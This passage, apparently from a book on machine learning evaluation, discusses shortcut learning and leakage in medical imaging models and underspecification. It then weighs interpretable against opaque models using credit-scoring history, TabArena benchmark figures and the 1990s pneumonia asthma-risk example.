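| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did in the internal test, and the networks with the highest internal scores did worst at Indiana. This is better evidence than the first comparison, in which the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how readily they labelled an image as pneumonia. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Pooling the data made the internal score a poor guide to how well the model would do at other hospitals, but it did not make the model worse, since the network trained on both full collections had a higher AUC at Indiana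 than either of the others.

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if the image shows which hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify where each image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left or right, which varies between hospitals. Cropping out the marker would not have helped much, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner et al., 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts.

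The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

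This problem was even more extreme in the early COVID-19 detectors, because many developers took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on data collected in the same way. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 older ones from NIH. Their second used COVID-19 and earlier images from the Valencia region, and they expected it to have less of this problem because its sources were more alike.

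DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks trained on each dataset on both datasets. In one direction the AUC fell from 0.992 on held-out images from the same dataset to 0.76 on the other dataset, and in the other direction it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. A logistic regression fitted to features from a network trained on ordinary photographs had just as large a gap, so simpler models can pick up shortcuts too. The gap also remained when the researchers relabelled the Valencia images so that only those with signs visible to a radiologist counted as positive. They did this to check whether the gap arose because the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently, since images in scientific papers tend to show clear signs of disease.

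DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues behind the high internal scores. Candidates included the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the published images, the image borders and the height of the patient's shoulders. To test the markers, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimate for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%, and very few of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect. The estimate for the positive image fell but stayed above 98%, so the marker was not the only cue. The network also relied partly on the lungs.

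No one knows whether detectors like these harmed anyone. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three researchers worked, reported that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

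### Models that tie on the test set

In the examples so far, the shortcut improves accuracy on the data, so any well-trained model is likely to use it. Sometimes a model can score equally well with or without the shortcut. Most photographs of birds show them in natural settings, for example, so a model may be able to label them correctly from either the shape of the bird or the background. Whether it can recognise a bird in a street then depends on which of the two it happened to learn.

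D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that a training procedure could return and $R_P$ the expected error on data from the training source $P$. The procedure is underspecified if there are many models in the set

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon\}$$

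where $\varepsilon$ is small. (This is essentially what other researchers call a Rashomon set.) A system of equations with more unknowns than equations has the same difficulty, because many solutions fit equally well and nothing in the equations favours one of them. The choice within $\mathcal{F}^*$ may come down to the random seed, the number from which the computer generates the network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the training cases.

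D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. On the usual test images, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two copies with nearly identical test scores could therefore easily differ by several points on pixelated images, and the test scores gave little or no indication of which copy would do better.

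The drop in average accuracy and the spread between copies are separate problems. If every copy's accuracy dropped by the same amount, that would mean the training data lacked something necessary for pixelated images. The spread means that the same data and procedure can produce better and worse models, which the developer cannot tell apart with the usual test. Making the network twice as wide or training it on more photographs doesn't necessarily prevent this. The researchers found a spread again in a larger network that was 86.2% accurate on ImageNet.

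They found similar differences in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The AUC of ten copies of the network varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of these copies had nearly the same calibration curves on the four familiar camera types but clearly different curves on the new one. A clinic that bought such a camera could get good or bad risk estimates depending on the random seed used to train its copy of the network.

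Underspecification can also affect fairness. The team trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy. The team also tested them on sentences that paired a man or a woman with an occupation. The correlation between a version's answers and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and it had almost no relationship to accuracy. A developer could therefore choose a version that relied less on gender without giving up accuracy, but would need a separate test to find it.

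Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, produced such ties deliberately by training several networks on one dataset with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. In one example, three networks answered questions about photographs almost identically while relying on different parts of the scene. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, a developer can't tell from test scores on data from the training source which model will work under new conditions. This can be consistent with the stable rankings that Hardt described, in which well-known image models kept roughly the same order on a new dataset. Hardt's rankings compare designs whose accuracies differ substantially, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of one design whose accuracies barely differ.

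### When the inputs contain the answer

A test score can also be too high because of leakage, which occurs when information about the correct answers reaches the model. Most shortcuts make a score misleading only for data from other sources, but leakage may make it wrong even for data from the same source.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields and sorted it into eight types. Some are basic mistakes, such as having no separate test set or leaving copies of the same case in both the training and the test data. Others involve giving the model inputs it shouldn't have. By May 2024 the researchers' running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals come from reviews that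 looked for errors, so they don't show what proportion of all papers is affected.

The medical cases often involve traces of a doctor's judgement. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink is excellent evidence in the collected photographs, because the doctor may have known things the photograph doesn't show. But a clinic would use the network before a doctor had reached a conclusion or drawn any ink.

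Leakage can be harder to spot in tables of numbers. Political scientists had published several papers in which complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a simple method whose coefficients people can read. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examined four of these papers and found that one team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, and two others had misused a dataset with values already filled in. If the method for filling gaps uses the outcomes, a missing figure for a country at war will resemble those of other countries at war, so the input contains a hint of the answer. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

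Peer review did not catch these errors. In their preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) write that nobody could have found them just by reading the publications. They recommend that researchers fill in a form explaining how they ruled out each type of leakage. Papers in prominent journals can have leakage too. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered leakage in it.

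### Shortcuts that survive external validation

Testing models on data from other hospitals is worth doing, since this external validation exposed the inflated scores in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 studies. But a lower score on external data does not by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that hospitals also differ in how they label images and how ill their patients are, and that an external score can even be higher than the internal one.

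DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a model at a new hospital will not reveal a shortcut that also works there. Suppose that more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals. A network that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray can use it to improve its score at both, and the improvement would look like skill at detecting the disease. The researchers showed that networks could recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. They also found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both of their datasets.

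They conclude from this that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. They reason that half of the performance disappeared in the external test and that shared shortcuts contributed to what was left. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external AUC came from shared shortcuts. Their experiments show that an external test can miss a shortcut, but not how often this happens.

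A shortcut that works everywhere can be a useful feature for some purposes. A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need has little reason to care whether the model relies on patients' lungs or their ages. Such shortcuts are harder to defend in diagnosis, and Zech and colleagues give an example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network that detects tubes may score well in every hospital that treats the condition, but in an emergency department it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet.

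Even a medically reasonable cue can mislead a doctor who doesn't know the model is using it. DeGrave told the Allen School that a network might infer from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and raise the estimated risk. He called this "not wrong per se" but unexpected and not transparent. A doctor who reads the output as a finding about the lungs and then adjusts for the patient's age will count age twice.

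### Which failures better tests can find

Better testing would have exposed most of these failures, and some of that testing needs no new data. Zech and colleagues' pooled AUC of 0.931 no longer looks impressive when AUC is calculated separately for each hospital. In the PadChest experiment, overall accuracy on the 110 test images would have been 70%, which suggests a mediocre model, but splitting the images by view and diagnosis shows what is wrong. To detect underspecification, a developer can train several copies of a model and compare them on degraded images or images from unfamiliar cameras.

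All of these tests require a developer to suspect a particular feature, such as the camera, the view or the marker, before splitting the data by it. In principle, any shortcut that could harm a patient must change the model's output for some input, so some test would always reveal it. But there are far too many possible inputs to try, and the cases a developer can collect may all have the same misleading association.

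Inspection is useful mainly because it suggests what to test. DeGrave and colleagues first noticed the markers using saliency maps, a method of disputed reliability that highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. They then confirmed the finding with a behavioural test in which they swapped the markers. Inspection can also show differences between models that test scores do not. Müller and Berens examined the networks' internal representations and found that some methods had separated the disease from the shortcut better than others, a difference that did not appear in the classification scores.

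Once developers know about a shortcut, they can often reduce its influence. In another experiment, Zhang, Ren and colleagues added a small patch to training photographs of cars, and the resulting networks changed their answer for about 34% of other photographs when the patch appeared on them. Training the networks further on pictures of other things with the patch added cut this to about 10%. Training on the same pictures without the patch helped much less. But the researchers had added the patch themselves, and they say they have no general method for discovering errors that nobody suspects.

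Finding leakage often requires looking at the data rather than inside the model. If the inputs are a table with named columns, a reviewer can check whether each value would be available when the model makes its prediction. This works even if the model is completely opaque, provided the developer also discloses how the values were prepared. Images have no named columns, so someone has to recognise an ink mark or an inverted colour scheme from the pixels.

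## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

In his 2001 paper, Breiman argued that a model people can read usually predicts less well than one they can't. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. If he was right, a hospital that insists on a readable model will miss some patients whom an opaque model would have found, which is a serious argument for using opaque models. Later evidence supports his claim for some kinds of data and contradicts it for others.

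### Hoadley's objection from credit scoring

Breiman drew partly on experience with his own methods. In 1984 he and three colleagues published CART, an algorithm for building decision trees. He later graded such trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. His random forests predicted better but were much harder to interpret.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scoring models at Fair, Isaac and Co. (now FICO), replied in the same journal that he had avoided the dilemma. His scorecards added up points, like the sleep apnea card, but for a few dozen characteristics. As Rudin recounts, Hoadley found that his models with 27 to 36 characteristics all did equally well on the test sample. He then added small adjustments for overlapping groups of customers, in case some characteristics mattered more in combination, but nothing improved on the main scorecard. The scorecard also slightly outperformed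 a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that another researcher at the company had built from the same data.

Breiman answered that Hoadley's method was an exception. One company's data could not prove him wrong, but Rudin had a similar experience in a very different field. From 2007 her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City from dispatchers' typed notes and records of underground equipment dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines, which are more complex, did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could follow the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem. Rudin concludes that readability made the predictions more accurate overall. Benchmarks rarely measure this benefit because they usually give every method the same finished dataset.

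### Why noisy data may allow a simple model

Rudin argues against Breiman's dilemma with an idea from the same paper. Breiman noticed that many datasets allow many different models with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, with $\hat{L}(f)$ the average loss of model $f$ on the data, the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)$ contains every model whose loss is within a negligible margin $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class. D'Amour and colleagues defined underspecification using the same set, but with expected error instead of measured loss. Breiman used the effect to argue that a statistician can't treat one well-fitting model as a discovery about nature. Rudin draws the more hopeful conclusion that if there are many good models, some of them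 are probably simple enough to understand. She summarises a mathematical version of this argument that she published with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr in 2022.

The argument starts with noise, which here means that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one of them later falls ill. A small invented example shows why this helps simple models. Suppose a complex model captures the underlying pattern for 98% of people and a simple one for 90%, and chance then reverses the outcome for a share $q$ of people, whatever their inputs. A model that captures the pattern for a share $a$ of people will have a measured accuracy of

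$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q = q + a(1-2q)$$

With no noise, the gap between the two models is 8 percentage points. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, their accuracies are 69.2% and 66.0%, a gap of 3.2 points. If the complex model is the best available and a developer considers a gap of 4 points negligible, the simple model is in the Rashomon set for the noisy problem but not for the clean one.

Noise also leads developers to choose simpler models. It makes the measured loss more variable, so a flexible model fits chance patterns in the training data and does worse on the test set. The developer responds by restricting the model class, for example to smaller trees or smoother curves. A larger share of the models in the restricted class are about equally good.

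The last step concerns simpler models still. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a simple class contained in $\mathcal{F}$, as low-degree polynomials are contained in the class of high-degree ones. Suppose that for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ there is some $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$ within a distance $\delta$ of it, where distance measures how much two functions differ. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include some $f$ and the whole ball $B_\delta(f)$ of functions within $\delta$ of it, then it must also include $g$:

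$$g \in B_\delta(f) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{L}(g) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{F}} \hat{L}(h) + \varepsilon$$

If several such balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each contains a different simple model nearly as good as the best complex one.

The conclusion depends on how well the simple class can imitate the complex one. Suppose a drug works only for patients who have both of two genes or neither. Half of patients have each gene, independently of the other. A model that adds up a separate effect for each gene can do no better than guessing, however noisy the results are, because neither gene makes any difference on average. Having many good models is not enough either, since they might all be complex and far from any simple one. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation.

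Rudin does not extend the argument to images and text. She calls these problems non-noisy because the input determines the answer, as when a photograph either contains a chair or doesn't. This is less true of medical images, since radiologists often disagree about what an X-ray shows. But noisy labels alone would not make a readable model competitive on images, because a short formula or small tree applied to raw pixels is a very poor approximation of a network that recognises shapes.

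### What counts as a simple model

Breiman and Rudin disagree partly because they compared different models. Rudin thinks that Breiman's "simple" models were mostly linear models and CART trees. A linear model that includes age must change the predicted score by the same amount for each additional year. She argues that the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off. An additive model can follow such a curve and still be short enough to write on a sheet of paper.

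She also argues that Breiman confused decision trees in general with the trees that CART finds. CART chooses one split at a time by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree, which computers in 1984 could not have done. Rudin says there is "a world of difference" between those trees and CART's.

A 2026 study by Billa and colleagues provides a test of that claim. It covered nine interpretable methods for regression (predicting a number) on 137 real datasets and seven for yes-or-no classification on 79. One of them, GOSDT, searches for optimal sparse trees of the kind Rudin recommends. Its trees were much smaller than those built by the ordinary method, which chooses one split at a time, but they were slightly less accurate and took about a hundred times as long to train. Optimising the whole tree therefore made trees easier to read,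 but on these datasets it did not remove the accuracy problem that Breiman had noticed.

Additive models have done better. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a curve for each input and can also include effects for pairs of inputs, was the most accurate method in the study. It ranked first in regression, ahead of a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models were near the bottom. In classification, the EBM had a small advantage and naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much for the researchers to rank them. Their main classification score was F1, which has the weaknesses described earlier, but they found no stable ranking with a score based on predicted probabilities either.

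These results show that readable models can differ greatly in accuracy, at least in regression. They also show a trade-off among readable models, since adding squares and products of the inputs to a linear model improved its regression results but gave people many more terms to read. The study included no opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing a readable model over an opaque one.

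### How far readable models fall behind on average

Researchers have compared interpretable and opaque models for decades. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested newer methods in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, comparing seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning methods on twenty tabular datasets. They searched extensively for each method's best settings and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This shows that interpretable models don't always predict worse, but not how much worse they might be on average.

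*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for predictions from tables, provides the most detailed figures. It uses 51 of the 1,053 datasets examined from earlier benchmarks, leaving out those that were duplicates, were too small, did not represent a real prediction task or had other defects. It tests 16 methods, with up to 200 further settings for most of them.

To summarise the results, they use a measure called improvability. For one dataset it is

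$$\text{Improvability} = \frac{\text{error of this method} - \text{error of the best method}}{\text{error of this method}} \times 100\%$$

An improvability of 20% means that the best method's error on that dataset is 20% lower than this method's. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is one minus the AUC. For numerical outcomes, it is the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a miss but gives extra weight to large ones. The averages over all 51 datasets, after tuning each method and combining its best versions, include the following.

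| Method | Can people read it? | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (a neural network) | No | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 8.3% |
| EBM | Yes | 14.4% |
| Random forest | No | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes | 30.6% |

LightGBM builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Even the method with the highest average accuracy has an improvability above zero, because no method is best on every dataset.

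The table partly supports Breiman. Linear models do much worse than neural networks, as he said, and the best opaque methods do better than the best readable one. But the EBM does slightly better than the random forest, the opaque method he invented. Given the methods available in 2001, people could reasonably have seen a dilemma, but someone choosing between an EBM and a random forest today would not.

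On a dataset where each method has exactly its average improvability and the best method has an AUC of 0.900, LightGBM would have an AUC of 0.891, the EBM 0.883 and logistic regression 0.856. If the task were instead to predict house prices and the best method's typical error were $10,000, the typical errors of these three methods would be about $10,900, $11,700 and $14,400, in the same order.

Whether an AUC of 0.883 instead of 0.891 matters depends on the decision. The EBM would correctly order eight fewer of every 1,000 random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. This might not change any treatment if the misordered patients are all far from the treatment threshold, but it could lead to deaths if they are close to it. A developer would need to compare the models' net benefit at the relevant threshold.

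The choice of method is also only one source of error. LightGBM with its default settings has an average improvability of 13.3%, so a team that doesn't tune it loses most of LightGBM's advantage over a carefully tuned EBM. Erickson and colleagues didn't improve the inputs further before testing the methods, and they note that doing so could raise accuracy and change the ranking. A readable model could gain more from this work if experts can look at the model and point out mistakes in the data, as in New York.

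Hand's result and TabArena's conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that always guessing the more common outcome is wrong for 40% of people, a simple model is wrong for 13%, and the best model is wrong for 10%. The simple model achieves 27 of the best model's 30 percentage points of improvement over guessing, or 90%. But the best model still makes 23% fewer errors than the simple one (3 out of 13). A bank that already uses a good scorecard would probably care more about the second figure, because it is the share of the bank's remaining mistakes that a better model could avoid.

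### Credit data and the new foundation models

Credit scoring, where Hoadley made his case, has since become a common test of whether interpretable models are less accurate. In 2018 FICO released data on 10,459 applications for home equity lines of credit for a public competition, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which asked for explanations of opaque models. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead. Rudin says that experiments on newer FICO data, like Hoadley's, show no trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

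The same data are part of TabArena, and the results there support her. The EBM and LightGBM both have an AUC of 0.799, and the best method has 0.801. That difference of 0.002 is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated tests, which is about 0.005. Logistic regression does a little worse, at 0.786. On another dataset, of 150,000 borrowers, the EBM's AUC is 0.865 and the best is 0.867.

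Rudin claimed more broadly in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. At the time, a new type of network, the tabular foundation model, was changing the ranking of methods for tabular data. Its developers train it in advance on a vast number of tables, often artificial ones. A bank then gives it a table of past loans with known outcomes, along with some new applications, and the network predicts the new outcomes without further training. It is opaque in a different way from LightGBM, because each prediction comes from passing the bank's table through a general-purpose network, and nobody builds a separate model of the bank's customers that an auditor could inspect.

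Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes such a network, with 53 million parameters in its classification version. At its release in May 2026, it outperformed every other model on TabArena without any tuning, and it beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on datasets of up to a million rows. A slower version that does more computation for each task led every other developer's models by over 200 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. A 200-point lead means that it should beat the next best competitor on about 76% of datasets.

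*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 and another foundation model, TabICLv2, had the best average results. Their advantage was largest when there were few past loans to learn from or when very few borrowers had defaulted.

Loan defaults are a clear example of a noisy outcome, so the claim that networks can't improve on other methods for such problems no longer holds. The evidence better fits a more modest claim, that the improvement over a good readable model is often small. By the 2025 TabArena Elo ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on 80% of datasets. But Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, not by how much, and many of these wins are as small as the one on the 150,000 borrowers.

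Even the modest claim has exceptions. One TabArena dataset contains financial figures for 5,910 Polish companies, and the task is to predict which will go bankrupt. The EBM has an AUC of 0.964, better than LightGBM's 0.957, but TabPFNv2, an earlier version of Prior Labs' network, reaches 0.981. That closes almost half of the gap between the EBM's AUC and a perfect score of 1. The dataset is fairly small, and Baesens and colleagues found the largest gains on datasets of this kind.

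Rudin could reply that an AUC of 0.981 shows that the problem was never very noisy. That may be true, but few people would have guessed it beforehand, since bankruptcy seems to depend heavily on luck. If researchers judge how noisy a problem is by how well the best model does, they will class any problem on which an opaque model succeeds as not noisy, and no result could count against the theory. To test it, they would need to estimate the noise separately, for example by checking how often cases with nearly identical inputs have different outcomes.

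A small improvement can also be worth having. Baesens and colleagues point out that better predictions affect a bank's loan prices, its provisions for bad debts and the capital it must hold. A lender with millions of customers might profit from a gain in AUC that no individual borrower would notice. This gives the bank a reason to want the opaque model, though it doesn't show that its customers would be better off.

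### Which kinds of data favour opaque models

TabArena's averages combine datasets with very different results. The table below shows results for some of these datasets, with each method tuned and combined as before. The last column shows the best result for any single type of method.

| What the model predicts | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AUC (higher is better)* | | | | |
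| Who will give blood | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Who has diabetes | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Who will default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Who will accept a coupon while driving | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Which airline passengers are satisfied | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| *Typical miss (lower is better)* | | | | |
| A person's healthcare costs | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,499 |
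| The noise an aircraft wing section makes | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| A property of protein structures | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

For yes-or-no outcomes, interpretable models usually predict almost as well as opaque ones. On at least 26 of the 30 datasets with such outcomes, the EBM's AUC is either higher than LightGBM's or less than 0.01 below it. Most of these datasets are about people, such as customers, borrowers and patients. Sometimes even a linear model is enough, as with the blood donor dataset.

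Improvability can exaggerate the gap when every method does well. On the airline data, the EBM's AUC of 0.986 is only 0.009 below the best, but the best method's error is roughly two thirds lower because so little error is left. Results like this raise the EBM's average improvability, even though ordering 986 of 1,000 pairs correctly would be good enough for many purposes.

The coupon data are an exception. Whether a driver accepts a coupon is surely a noisy outcome, yet the best method ranks 852 of every 1,000 pairs correctly and the EBM only 807. The EBM probably does worse because acceptance depends on combinations of several things, such as the type of coupon, the time of day and who else is in the car, which curves for one or two inputs can't capture. Other readable models, such as rule sets, might do better, since a rule can combine any number of conditions. The data come from a 2017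 paper on interpretable rule sets that Rudin co-wrote, but TabArena does not include rule sets, so its results do not show how much of the gap they would close.

Opaque models have a larger advantage when the task is to predict a number, especially a physical measurement. On at least seven of the 13 datasets of this type, the EBM's error is 8% or more above LightGBM's. When predicting the noise of a wing section, the EBM is typically off by 1.94 decibels, compared with 1.07 for the best method. This fits Rudin's theory, since careful physical measurements contain little random error and the quantities interact in complicated ways. The EBM has the lowest error of any method when predicting healthcare costs, which are also numbers but depend more on chance.

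It also agrees with Billa and colleagues' finding that, among readable models, flexibility clearly improved regression results but made little consistent difference to classification. They suggest that predicting a number shows how well each method fits the shape of the data, while in classification the classes overlap and the results depend heavily on where a method places the boundary between them.

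The EBM's accuracy relative to other methods varies between medical datasets. It predicts complications after a heart attack slightly better than LightGBM and slightly worse than the best method. On data about the health risks of 1,014 pregnant women, it does much worse than both. TabArena scores this task by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower scores are better. The EBM scores 0.557, LightGBM 0.461 and the best method 0.405.

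However, the second dataset may not be a fair test of diagnostic skill. K-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the outcomes of the most similar training cases, ranks last on average in TabArena but beats the EBM on this dataset with a score of 0.490. This suggests that many women in the test data have near duplicates in the training data, a form of leakage that favours models able to memorise cases.

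All of these comparisons use test data drawn at random from the same source as the training data, because Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets that need to be split by time or by group. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about how readable and opaque models compare at a new hospital or in a later year. Billa and colleagues tested readable methods under one artificial change, using test cases with outcomes in a range missing from the training data. The EBM and symbolic regression stayed among the best methods for regression, while ordinary decision trees fell in the ranking.

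The accuracy argument for opaque models is much stronger for photographs, scans, recordings and free text. Deep networks dominate these tasks, which Rudin does not dispute. A hospital can sometimes turn an image into a table and apply an interpretable model to that. For example, a radiologist might record the width of the heart and the presence of fluid. The result depends on whether those measurements include everything in the image that matters for the diagnosis, and the radiologist's work adds expense.

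A developer can estimate from the type of data whether a readable model will be less accurate, but not reliably for a particular dataset. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which of two readable methods would do better from properties such as a dataset's size and how nearly linear it is. This worked for most pairs of methods in regression but hardly ever in classification, which includes most decisions about whether to treat, lend or detain. Developers can instead try both readable and opaque models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a small tree, then trying an additive model, then more complex methods, and measuring the gain at each step. A hospital that does this will know how much accuracy it would lose on its own patients by using a readable model, and can decide whether readability is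 worth the loss.

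## What can reading a model reveal that its score cannot?

The usual argument for a hospital giving up some accuracy to use a readable model is that people who read the model can find dangerous mistakes that testing misses. The standard example comes from models that researchers built in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It is a good example, but people often retell it inaccurately and draw broader conclusions than it supports. Much of the evidence comes from an additive model that researchers later trained on the same data.

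### How to read an additive model

When an additive model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, its curves add up to a total in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), used the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

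where $p$ is the patient's probability of dying, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $f_j$ is the curve for input $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is an extra term for a pair of inputs, which a reader can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The training algorithm fits the single curves first, then ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for and keeps the best. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

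Caruana and colleagues shifted each curve to average zero over the training patients, so a positive value raises a patient's risk and a negative value lowers it. In their data 10.9% of patients died, which is a log odds of about −2.1. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. With all other terms at zero, the predicted risk is 8.5% at age 40, 10.9% at 70 and 14.7% at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log odds. One point multiplies the odds by 2.7 and raises the 86-year-old's risk to about 32%.

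Someone who thinks a curve is wrong can set it to zero or redraw it and work out exactly how each patient's prediction will change. They also need to check any pairwise terms that use the same input.

### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers wanted to estimate each pneumonia patient's risk of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Their AUC was 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and they were ahead by about 0.02 on another.

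The team also tried a method that produces if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors, when asked about the rule, said it probably reflected a real pattern. Hospitals usually admitted these patients, often straight to intensive care, and people with asthma probably noticed breathing trouble early and sought help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

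The evidence that the neural network ranked asthma patients as low-risk is indirect, though some later accounts present it as an observation. Caruana and colleagues report that the rule-based method revealed the pattern and that logistic regression had learned it too. They inferred that the neural networks must also have learned it, which is likely, since the networks fitted the same data more accurately. They could have checked by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in some records and seeing whether the predicted risk fell.

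That check would not have removed the team's main worry. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, but they didn't know what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. They therefore chose logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight on asthma.

The later additive model showed that they had reason to worry. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 9,847 patients from one of the original datasets and tested it on 4,352 others, where its AUC of 0.858 was slightly higher than those of a random forest and boosted trees. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. (Caruana's 2017 account mentions heart disease and chest pain.) Nobody had noticed the patterns other than asthma in the 1990s because the rule-based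 method had produced no rules about them. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was again the reason but had not confirmed it.

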